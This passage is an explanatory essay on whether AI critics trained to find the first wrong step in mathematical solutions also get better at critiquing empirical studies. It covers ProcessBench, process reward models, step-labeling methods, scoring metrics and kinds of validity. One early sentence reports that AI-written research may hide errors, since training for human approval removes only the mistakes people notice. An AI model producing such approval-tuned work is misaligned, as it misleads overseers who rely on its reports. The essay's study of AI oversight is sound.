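# Whether skill at locating errors in mathematics transfers to critiquing empirical research

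## What would it mean for the skill to transfer?

In machine learning, a critic is a model that reads work by a person or another model, such as a proof, a computer program or a scientific paper, and reports what is wrong with it. Much of the research on critics uses mathematics, where a critic reads a solution step by step and points to the first wrong step. Developers would also like critics to do empirical critique, which means judging whether a study's design, statistics and interpretation support its claims. For example, a critic might notice that an experiment lacks a control group, or that a conclusion goes beyond what the measurements support.

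It is an open question whether practice on mathematics makes a critic better at critiquing empirical research. An undated essay, *Should we just be building more datasets?*, raises the concern that a model may become very good at finding errors in formal subjects but carry little of that skill over to philosophy or economics. The answer matters to anyone who relies on models to check work that people cannot check themselves.

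### Why developers want critics, and why they train them on mathematics

Part of the demand comes from volume. AI systems have begun to conduct research at scale, and by 2026 language models were already writing many peer reviews (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*). The number of qualified human reviewers is not growing as fast.

AI-written research may also contain errors that people tend to miss, because training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes they notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. A wrong conclusion in that field could lead a company to deploy an unsafe system before anyone found the mistake.

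The same paper sorts research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria that experts agree on, and the standard example is proving a theorem. Without such criteria, a task is fuzzy, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, as when deciding what a research paper implies, which is one of the paper's examples. Some parts of empirical critique are crisp, such as checking that percentages add up to 100, but most of it is towards the fuzzy end.

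Training on crisp tasks takes far fewer resources than training on fuzzy ones. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its good outputs, so a person or program must grade what the model produces. Ye and Benton (2026) explain in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* that grading takes very little when a program can compare an answer with a known solution, but uses up the time of scarce experts on fuzzy tasks. Mathematics is also one of the few fields where developers can generate and verify long chains of reasoning in bulk, according to *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025).

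Checking only a solution's final answer can miss faulty steps, and it does not show where an error began. Researchers therefore built process reward models, which score each step for correctness. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) contrasts them with outcome reward models, which give one score to the finished output. Process reward models and step-by-step critiques developed mainly in mathematics, and their central difficulty has been getting reliable step labels without paying people to mark every step, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

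Proof-checking software now supplies some of those labels. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote proofs that paired each sentence of ordinary prose with a formal step. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, tested the formal steps in order, and a second model discarded failures that it classified as problems with the notation alone. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without human annotators. A proof checker cannot test whether a questionnaire measures what its designers think it measures.

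### How researchers score a critic

Error localization means identifying where an error occurs. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, a critic localizes the error by answering "step 4", but not by answering "step 7" or "something is wrong".

Ground truth is the accepted record of the errors in a piece of work. If three experts agree that step 4 is the first wrong step, then 4 is the label, and a critic that answers 5 is marked wrong even if its reasons are good. ProcessBench, a test of error localization in mathematics, uses labels based on this kind of agreement. The record for a research paper is usually less complete because it includes only the errors that someone has found.

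Precision is the share of a critic's objections that count as correct, and recall is the share of the recorded errors that the critic finds. Suppose a paper has ten recorded errors and a critic raises eight objections, four of which each match a different recorded error. The critic's precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%.

F1 combines two rates into one figure by taking their harmonic mean:

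F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The critic above has an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of the two rates. A critic with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average of the two rates is 55%.

F1 refers to different pairs of rates in different papers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that contain none. A critic that locates 80% of the errors but clears only 20% of the correct solutions scores 32% on that measure. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to review conference papers, combines precision and recall. F1 scores of 75 from one paper and 45 from the other are not on a common scale, so the difference between them is not evidence for or against transfer.

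Precision also depends on how objections are judged to be correct. The simplest method counts an objection as correct only if it matches a recorded error. If three of ten objections match the record, three are true but missing from it, and four are false, measured precision is 30%, although 60% of the objections are true. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cites an example from SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in papers, in which a critic's valid finding was not among the recorded errors. Ryu and colleagues instead judge each objection directly. It must rest on correct premises and raise at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold. A spurious objection sounds reasonable but fails one of these conditions, because it is false or does not matter to the claim.

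Pass@k counts an error as found if the critic finds it in at least one of k attempts. If a critic has a 20% chance of catching an error on each reading, it has an 83% chance of catching it at least once in eight independent readings (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts are less independent than that, so the actual chance is lower. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a test on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With eight attempts, the two verifiers compared still missed roughly 40% of the recorded errors, and they raised several objections per paper that matched no recorded error. Somebody would have to read all of those objections, so a pass@8 score makes a critic look better than it should when compared with a single-attempt score.

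### Three tests of transfer

Researchers can look for transfer in three ways. They can compare models to see whether those better at locating mathematical errors are also better at critiquing empirical research. They can test whether a single model finds mathematical errors and empirical flaws equally well. They can also train a critic on mathematics and measure how its performance on other material changes.

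One small set of results shows what is wrong with both comparisons. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. The errors were of four types, and the type called "general issues" runs from typos to contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. The models found these shares of the planted errors:

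| Model | Mathematics | Numerics | Citations | General issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 80.0% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5% | 55.8% | 9.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 26.7% |

The models rank in the same order in the table's columns for mathematics, general issues and citations. The match between mathematics and general issues could reflect transfer, but skill at checking algebra can hardly help a model notice that a paper misreports somebody else's result. General ability or thoroughness would produce the same table. Comparisons across models always have this weakness, because a stronger model tends to do better at everything, so two skills can rise together without either improving the other.

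Adjusting for general ability would help if researchers had a good measure of it and enough models to compare. They may not need to adjust much among the strongest models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that the strongest proprietary and open models score about the same on its proof-checking part, mostly between 60 and 65, and takes this as a sign that stronger general reasoning need not bring better proof-checking. That weakens the confound, but scores this close leave very little variation to correlate with anything. A search found no study that correlates models' scores on finding mathematical errors with their scores on critiquing empirical research. A clear lack of correlation across a wide range of models would still count against transfer, but a positive correlation would be much less conclusive.

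Comparing scores along a row holds general ability fixed, because the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 found a larger share of the mathematical errors than of the general issues, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. Neither gap is firm, because the margins of error run from 12 to 17 percentage points either way. Even with more papers, the two scores would be hard to compare. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that they calibrated severity within each type of error and not between types. A "subtle" mathematical error in this benchmark is a flipped sign on a minor term, while a "subtle" general issue is a typo. A model that finds 70% of one type and 50% of the other may be worse at finding the second type, or may have faced harder examples of it.

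Subject knowledge also distorts the comparison. Under a longer, structured prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18.2% of the planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers and at least 57.8% in a matching set of machine-learning papers. The models seem to know the machine-learning literature better, which is the explanation Zubeldia and colleagues offer, although a different model planted the errors in each set and that may account for some of the gap. If a change of field can triple the score on one type of error, a gap between two types is weak evidence about general skill at finding errors. Even equal rates on equally difficult examples would not show transfer, because the model could have learned the two skills separately.

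The training test avoids these problems by varying only the training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model with 500 updates each. The copy trained to check Lean-labeled proofs improved from 48.2% to 74.7% on a held-out set of 200 proofs, where a proof counts only if the critic labels every step correctly. A copy trained to check human-labeled solutions reached 60.3%. Another copy was trained to solve problems instead. Its accuracy on problems of that kind rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its proof-checking score was 48.3%, almost the same as at the start. Since all the copies began with the same knowledge and took the same test, the differences come from the training. "Trained on mathematics" is therefore too loose a description, and training to solve problems has to be distinguished from training to check solutions.

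A training test can still mislead, because some of the gain may come only from learning the answer format. The smallest untrained model in that study, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored near zero on three benchmarks because it rarely wrote its labels in the required form. The training method also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that gains in solving mathematics carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others, and that they carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked examples. A null result from imitation would therefore not rule out transfer under reinforcement learning.

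Transfer may also depend on direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended chat prompts improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but gains on open-ended tasks depended on a learned reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended. That slightly weakens the case for transfer from proofs to papers, although both of these studies concern models that answer questions, and models that critique may behave differently.

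### The experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would train a critic on mathematics and test it on empirical research. It needs two critics trained from the same base model with the same recipe, number of updates and output format. One learns to find errors in mathematics, while the other gets an equal amount of training that involves no mathematical critique, such as solving problems. Both then read the same real studies, some of them sound and some with flaws in design, statistics or interpretation that experts have established. When a critic raises an objection that does not match an established flaw, experts judge it without knowing which critic wrote it. This judging is expensive but necessary because, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, generalization to a task cannot be measured directly unless someone can score the task.

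Suppose the studies contain 200 recorded flaws, and the control critic finds 60 of them while the critic trained on mathematics finds 90, both with 40% precision. That would be good evidence of transfer, provided that the extra 30 include flaws of design and interpretation. If they are all in the papers' equations, the critic's improvement is still in mathematics. If precision drops to 20% as recall rises, the training may only have lowered the critic's threshold for reporting a flaw. If the two critics score alike, the skill did not transfer for that model and training recipe, though it might in larger models.

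Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares how well two critics find flaws in real studies when the critics differ only in their training in mathematical critique. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web in December 2026 found none, though they could have missed a paper.

Two existing studies each supply about half of the experiment needed to test this transfer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have the matched critics, but all their tests are mathematical. Ryu and colleagues have the research papers and test whether training on them transfers to code review, legal contracts and feedback on stories, but they include no critic trained specifically on mathematics. Both groups used 4-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 family, so combining the two designs looks feasible. A null result at that size would be hard to interpret, though, because two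 critics that both struggle to follow a paper will score alike whatever their training. The untrained model that Ryu and colleagues started from had an F1 of only 22.7 on papers from Nature-family journals.

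## How do models find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution?

Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, each written in steps numbered from 0. For each solution, a critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

One problem asks for the whole number n, between 0 and 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. In shortened form, the solution runs:

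- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The first wrong step is step 2, which uses the wrong formula for cosine's symmetry about 180°. The correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and n is 152, while steps 2 and 3 lead to 28.

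Step 3 applies a true rule correctly, but to a value that is already wrong, so people could disagree about whether the step is an error. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dispute by having the critic find only the first error and ignoring everything after it.

### Where the solutions and labels come from

The problems come from four public datasets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems and supplies 400 of the solutions. MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have harder problems, up to Olympiad level, and supply 1,000 solutions each. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, so none of the errors in the benchmark were planted.

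Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. They had a reference solution, because many of the problems are hard even for doctoral students. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and they lost about 30% of the solutions during labeling.

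Discarding disputed solutions makes the ground truth more reliable, but it may also remove the cases that are hardest to judge. Disagreement was common even among the solutions that were kept. On erroneous solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the first three experts all agreed only 47.8% of the time. A ProcessBench score therefore measures how well a critic does on solutions where experts could eventually agree on an answer.

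The labels also showed that, on hard problems, a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

### How the score punishes false alarms

A critic is right about an erroneous solution only if it names the exact step, and right about a correct solution only if it answers −1. For a critic that is right on 80% of the erroneous solutions and 60% of the correct ones, the F1 of these two accuracies is:

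F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69

This critic wrongly reports an error in 40% of the correct solutions. If it did so in only 10% and located errors equally well, its F1 would rise to 0.85. A critic that reports an error in every solution has an F1 of 0, no matter how many errors it locates.

The score is also low for a critic that rarely flags errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports one model that accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors, giving it an F1 of 7.7 out of 100.

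Errors tend to occur early in a solution, but according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a critic using position alone could locate the error in at most about 19% to 23% of erroneous solutions, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model with a simple prompt, located 52% of the errors in GSM8K and 33% of those in Omni-MATH. Even a small model therefore gets some information from the content of the steps, though less on hard problems.

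### Process reward models and critics that write

A process reward model gives each step a score but no explanation. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a number at the end of each step. The first step that scores below a threshold is taken as the first error. For the cosine solution, such a model might output 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the first error would be step 2, counting from 0.

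The alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning. It can be an ordinary language model prompted to examine the solution step by step and finish with the number of the first wrong step, or a model with extra training for the task. On the cosine solution, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the formula from step 2 with θ = 30°. The two sides had opposite signs, and the model gave step 2 as its answer.

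Language models prompted to act as critics had the highest scores in the 2024 tests by Zheng and colleagues. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four datasets, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model scored 56.5, and the others ranged from 26.6 to 42.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics benefit from reasoning at length before judging a step.

Size explains part of that gap, because the process reward models had at most 8 billion parameters. At equal size, a process reward model can outperform a prompted critic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored only 19.9 as a prompted critic, but training it on step labels produced the process reward model that scored 56.5.

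The two kinds of system may also fail differently. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompted models tend to report too many errors on *LSR-Ben*, a similar test for science and logic, while process reward models tend to miss errors. The pattern is less regular on ProcessBench. On its OlympiadBench problems, QwQ-32B-Preview reported errors in 45% of the correct solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, another prompted model, did so in only 7% and missed most of the real errors.

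### How developers label the steps

Training a process reward model normally requires many solutions with a label on each step. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions that OpenAI released in 2023. Many developers have a model produce the labels instead, to avoid the cost of human labeling.

The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, judges a step by whether a model can reach the right answer from it. To label step 2 of a solution, a developer gives a model the problem and steps 0 to 2, has it finish the solution several times, and compares each final answer with the known one. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. Its hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "wrong" otherwise. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successes before a step counted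 as correct, and the models trained on those labels performed worse.

To compare sources of labels, they trained process reward models on human labels, on sampled labels, and on the judgments of a larger language model that read each step. The models had these F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
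| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Larger model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

The model trained on human labels had the best average score, with less than a third of the data used for the others. That comparison is not fully controlled because the human labels cover different solutions. The other two models trained on the same 860,000 solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. The model trained on labels from sampling did best on the easy GSM8K problems but fell far behind on the hard ones.

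### Why sampled labels locate errors less well

Zhang and colleagues explain that a sampled label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, whereas a critic needs to know whether the step itself is right. A solution can still reach the right answer after a wrong step, or miss it after a correct one.

A wrong step is labeled correct when a later step repairs it. A model continuing from step 2 of the cosine solution might detect that cos 208° is negative and cos(−28°) is positive, go back, and reach 152. If at least one of eight continuations does this, step 2 gets a hard label of "correct".

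Models can even recover from an error without correcting it in their written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On GSM8K problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the written error remained uncorrected. Errors this simple may be unusually easy to recover from. Without an inserted error, the same models combined wrong reasoning with a right answer in fewer than 2% of cases. The Omni-MATH figures above are better evidence that flawed solutions often reach right answers on hard problems.

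A correct step gets labeled as wrong when every continuation from it fails, which is more likely if the problem is too hard for the model writing the continuations. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their process reward model trained on sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on human labels. The first model had probably learned in part to predict failure on hard problems, so it marked correct steps as wrong.

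Sampling from a stronger model does not solve the problem. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to write the continuations, then compared the resulting labels with human labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 61% to 67% of the steps, depending on the model, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

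Cleaning the labels helps considerably. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and they stopped counting those as successes. This raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from 30.4 to 44.3. They then trained the model repeatedly, replacing labels that differed sharply from its own scores, and F1 reached 57.4. Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the solutions where the sampled labels matched the larger model on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting process reward models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

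Developers can miss poor error localization if they test only whether a process reward model picks solutions with correct final answers, because those solutions can still contain faulty steps. In a common test, the model picks the best of eight solutions and is scored on whether the final answer is right. A model trained on sampled labels scored 65.9% on this test and one trained on human labels scored 64.9%, but the model trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench.

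### Teaching a critic to write its reasons

Training a model to write critiques requires examples of good critiques as well as labels. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that existing critics often repeated a solution's reasoning and then approved it. To get better examples, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step of some PRM800K solutions twice. The second critique had to check the step in a different way or look for faults in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second critiques' judgments matched the human labels on every step. The model then merged the two critiques of each step into one.

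The first critique had accepted 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the final training data, and the second reading corrected those mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 4,500 of the merged critiques, which raised its average score on ProcessBench from about 33 to 52.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the critic's final answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. The average score reached about 66 with 40,700 human-labeled solutions and 62 with 14,200 automatically labeled ones. To label solutions with wrong final answers automatically, the researchers sampled continuations from each step. They counted a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from all later steps failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions in which no step met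 this rule. Sampled labels can therefore train a good critic if developers are selective about which ones they keep, although the different amounts of data prevent an exact comparison with human labels.

RefCritic needs no step labels at all. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first trained a critic on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger model. This improved its verdicts on whether solutions were right, from 51.8% to 80.6% accuracy in one test, but the critiques barely helped another model fix its mistakes. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

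- The critic gets 1 point if its verdict on the whole solution is right.
- If the solution is wrong and the critic says so, a second model writes eight new solutions with the help of the critique. The critic gets the share of these that reach the right answer.

If six of the eight revised solutions are right, the critic receives 1 + 6/8 = 1.75 points. A critique that correctly rejects the solution but gives no useful advice might receive little more than 1 point. Both rewards require only the problem's known final answer. To save computation, Tang and colleagues used the verdict reward alone for the first 600 training steps and added the revision reward for the last 300.

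RefCritic can locate errors because its critiques discuss the solution's reasoning. For the ProcessBench test, a separate language model read each critique and extracted the number of the step identified there as wrong. Training probably encouraged specific criticism, since naming the actual fault helps revision more than a general warning does. The critiques also became much longer during reinforcement learning, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text) in one of the two versions.

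But much of this ability existed before the training. The stronger version of RefCritic started from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that scored 68.8 on ProcessBench with prompting alone, and training raised its score to 77.1. The weaker version rose from 49.7 to 68.0. Tang and colleagues tested the two rewards separately, but they measured the effect on revised answers, not on error localization, so it is unclear how much the revision reward helped the model find the first wrong step.

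Like sampled labels, the verdict reward treats every solution with a right final answer as correct, so a critic that finds a real error in such a solution receives no reward.

### Scores since 2024

These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| System | Year | Main training signal for finding errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (Zheng and colleagues) | 2024 | None added, prompt only | 87.9 |
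| Process reward model, 72B (Zhang and colleagues) | 2025 | Sampled labels that a model judge confirmed | 78.3 |
| RefCritic, 14B (Tang and colleagues) | 2025 | Verdicts and revised answers | 77.1 |
| DeepCritic, 7B (Yang and colleagues) | 2025 | Human step labels | 66.3 |
| Process reward model, 7B (Xie and colleagues) | 2026 | Corrected sampled labels | 57.4 |

The specialized critics of 2025 scored lower than o1-mini did the year before, but they are open models that other researchers can run and modify. The 2026 entry comes from a study of how to make labels cheaply, which did not aim for the highest score.

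Tang and colleagues mistakenly list the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Zhang and colleagues at 56.5, which is the score of the older model trained on PRM800K. Its actual score is 73.5, higher than that of the weaker version of RefCritic, so the claim that RefCritic outperforms systems with step-level training holds only for some of them.

Final answers alone are much less useful for training a model that only outputs scores. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model so that its score at every point in a solution predicted the final score. It reached 44.9 on ProcessBench, the highest in that comparison among models trained without step labels. RefCritic's much higher score suggests that written reasoning makes up for missing step labels, but the two models also started from different base models.

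ProcessBench still distinguishes among small models and among training methods, and recent papers such as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) and *GPRM* (2026) use it to do so. It is probably less informative about the strongest models of 2026. The scores above include none of them, but o1-mini was already within 12 points of the maximum in 2024, and general models have become far better at mathematics since then. Zheng and colleagues also warn that some labels may be wrong, especially on the hardest problems, so a perfect critic might score below 100.

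### What the methods take from mathematics

The steps of a mathematical solution come in order and build on one another, so there is usually a single place where the reasoning first goes wrong. These methods depend on that order because it lets a critic answer with one step number and lets a developer test a step by continuing the solution from it.

Most of the problems also have a final answer that a program can check. Sampled labels and both of RefCritic's rewards depend on this answer. Zheng and colleagues also used it to check their human labels, and discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error marked by the annotators. Proofs often have no such answer, so developers have to grade them in other ways.

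The written problem and solution also contain everything needed to judge a step, apart from general mathematical knowledge. A process reward model scores a step from the problem and the steps so far. The annotators used reference solutions because the problems were difficult, not because the solutions left out facts about the world. QwQ-32B-Preview needed only the formula and one test angle to reject step 2 of the cosine solution.

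## How does a flaw in an experiment differ from a wrong step in a derivation?

The cosine solution failed because one of its steps used a false formula. A study can fail even though everything in it is true. Imagine a paper that proposes a new way of training language models. In shortened form, it reads:

- Line 1: We trained 15 small language models with the new method and 15 with the standard method.
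- Line 2: We used the best of 40 settings for the new method and the best of 5 for the standard method.
- Line 3: We compared the two groups on 20 tasks.
- Line 4: On logic puzzles, the new method's models averaged 62% and the standard method's 58%, t(28) = 2.10, p = .045.
- Line 5: The new method produces better language models.

Line 4 gives the result of a t-test. The t-value is the gap between the two groups divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The 28, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of models minus two. The t-value and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

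### Three flaws and no false sentence

Line 2 reports the tuning accurately, but the design is flawed because the new method had eight times as many chances to find good settings. Its models may have scored higher because of the extra tuning, and the standard method might have matched their scores if it had also had 40 tries.

The statistical flaw is that chance alone would produce, on average, one significant result out of 20. If the methods were equally good and the tasks independent, the probability of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which turns .045 into .90. The sample is also small, with 15 models per group, and the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap runs from about 0.1 to 7.9. Lines 3 and 4, including the p-value, are still correct.

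Line 5 contains a flaw of interpretation, because it generalizes from small models and one kind of puzzle to language models in general. It might still be true. If larger and fairer experiments later showed that the new method does produce better models, every line of the paper would be true, but the paper would still give little reason to believe its conclusion.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, introduce their theory of validity with the case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to solve mathematics problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded in 1911 that the horse was responding to subtle signals from the researchers about when to start and stop. Pfungst could accept that the horse tapped the right number of times and still dispute what people had inferred from it.

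A mathematical argument can also contain only true statements and still not support its conclusion. In a proof, though, the gap lies between particular lines, and a reader can ask what would fill it. The gap in the invented study is harder to describe because it depends on what else might have caused the result.

### Four kinds of validity

Shadish and colleagues define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. They distinguish four kinds, each with its own question about a study of cause and effect:

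| Kind of validity | Question | Weak point in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Do the presumed cause and the outcome vary together, and how strongly? | 20 comparisons and only 30 models |
| Internal | Did the presumed cause produce the difference? | The new method also had more tuning |
| Construct | Do the things studied represent the general ideas in the claim? | Logic puzzles stand for the quality of a language model |
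| External | Does the effect hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures? | All the models were small |

Whether an experiment establishes a cause is partly independent of whether its result applies elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial can show that access to AI caused a difference without showing that it would do so for other tasks, organizations or versions of the system.

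Improving one kind of validity can also weaken another. Suppose the researchers test their models on 100 tasks instead of 20. The results are then better evidence of the models' general performance, but the extra comparisons create more chances of a false positive. A critic that asks for more tasks should also ask for a correction for multiple comparisons.

The framework comes from the social sciences but also suits machine learning. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research on large models, where the ideal experiment is often too expensive to run. The paper gives the example of recent models with a new architecture that outperform older ones. The architecture may not be the cause, because over the same years developers also changed the training data, making it more like benchmark tasks.

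### Six differences

The error in the cosine solution is in step 2, but the unfair tuning in the invented study spans two lines. The two numbers in line 2 are a problem only because of what line 5 concludes from them. Two annotators with this same flaw in mind might therefore mark different lines, and a critic scored on naming the exact line would match only one of them.

Many flaws are also omissions. The invented study needed 40 settings for the standard method, a correction for multiple comparisons and a test on larger models, but a reader can't mark any sentence as the error for these. In Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, about half of the 11 listed types of limitation in AI papers are things that researchers left out or did too little of. Examples are comparing a method with too few competing methods and omitting an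 ablation study, which removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. To create some of their test cases, Xu and colleagues had a language model delete the relevant details from good papers.

Proofs can have omissions too, but the theorem determines what its proof must cover. If a proof about all whole numbers deals only with even ones, anyone can work out that the odd ones are missing. No comparable rule determines which controls an experiment needs. Shadish and colleagues describe their lists of threats to validity as aids to thinking, and say the lists should change as researchers discover new threats and find old ones obsolete.

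The third difference is that a reader can check the cosine solution from the text alone, but to judge line 2 of the study, the reader also has to know how much the standard method depends on its settings. Five tries may be plenty if the method works about equally well with any settings. The paper might also have left out line 2, and then the reader would have to suspect the problem without any sign of it.

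Some questions remain open even for a reader who knows the whole literature. König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models cannot by themselves show whether a result holds for large ones. Somebody has to train larger models to find out. A critic can therefore object that line 5 is unsupported, but cannot tell from the text alone whether it is false.

Outside knowledge also helps a critic notice that researchers have measured the wrong thing. König and colleagues describe studies of whether models leak private data from their training. To save money, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the private data several times, although original training usually uses each example only once. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so these studies tend to overestimate the leak. A critic who didn't know this could check every calculation in such a paper and find nothing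 wrong.

Whether something counts as a flaw can also depend on the claim. The formula in step 2 of the cosine solution is false whatever the solution is trying to prove. The unequal tuning would be harmless if the paper claimed only that the new method can reach 62% on these puzzles. When the claim is that the new method beats the standard one, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of experiment designs, classes the same tuning as an unfair comparison. Shadish and colleagues argue more generally that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. Even a randomized experiment can lead to an invalid inference, for example if more people drop out of one group than the other. Researchers can sometimes repair an empirical flaw by rewriting the sentence that states the claim, without collecting new data.

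Empirical flaws also vary in severity. Comparing 40 settings against 5 looks unfair, 40 against 35 hardly matters, and nobody can name the number in between at which the comparison becomes sound. With multiple comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive also rises gradually, from 5% with one comparison to about 10% with two, 23% with five and 64% with 20, again assuming independent tasks. Unlike judging step 2, labeling papers as flawed or sound therefore requires a cutoff, and two careful annotators may choose different ones.

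The last difference, expert agreement, is smaller than it may seem. Experts often disagreed about the ProcessBench solutions, and they can agree fairly well about criticisms of papers. Xu and colleagues had pairs of experts rate criticisms written by language models, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for the importance of a criticism and 0.72 for its soundness. However, the experts were judging criticisms they were given, and they could revise their scores after seeing the paper's actual reviews. Two experts who read the same paper independently may each raise valid points that the other does not.

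Disagreements about the two kinds of error probably also have different causes. If two mathematicians disagree about step 2, they can settle it by trying an angle of 30°. Two experts can accept every fact about the invented study and still disagree about how much the extra tuning matters, because their answers depend on what they expect a fair comparison to show. Shadish and colleagues hold that assessing validity always involves fallible human judgment.

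### Impossible averages

Some errors in empirical research resemble errors in mathematics. They make the reported numbers inconsistent with each other, and a reader can show this by calculation.

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people each rate something from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean rating of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but no total gives this mean:

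145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

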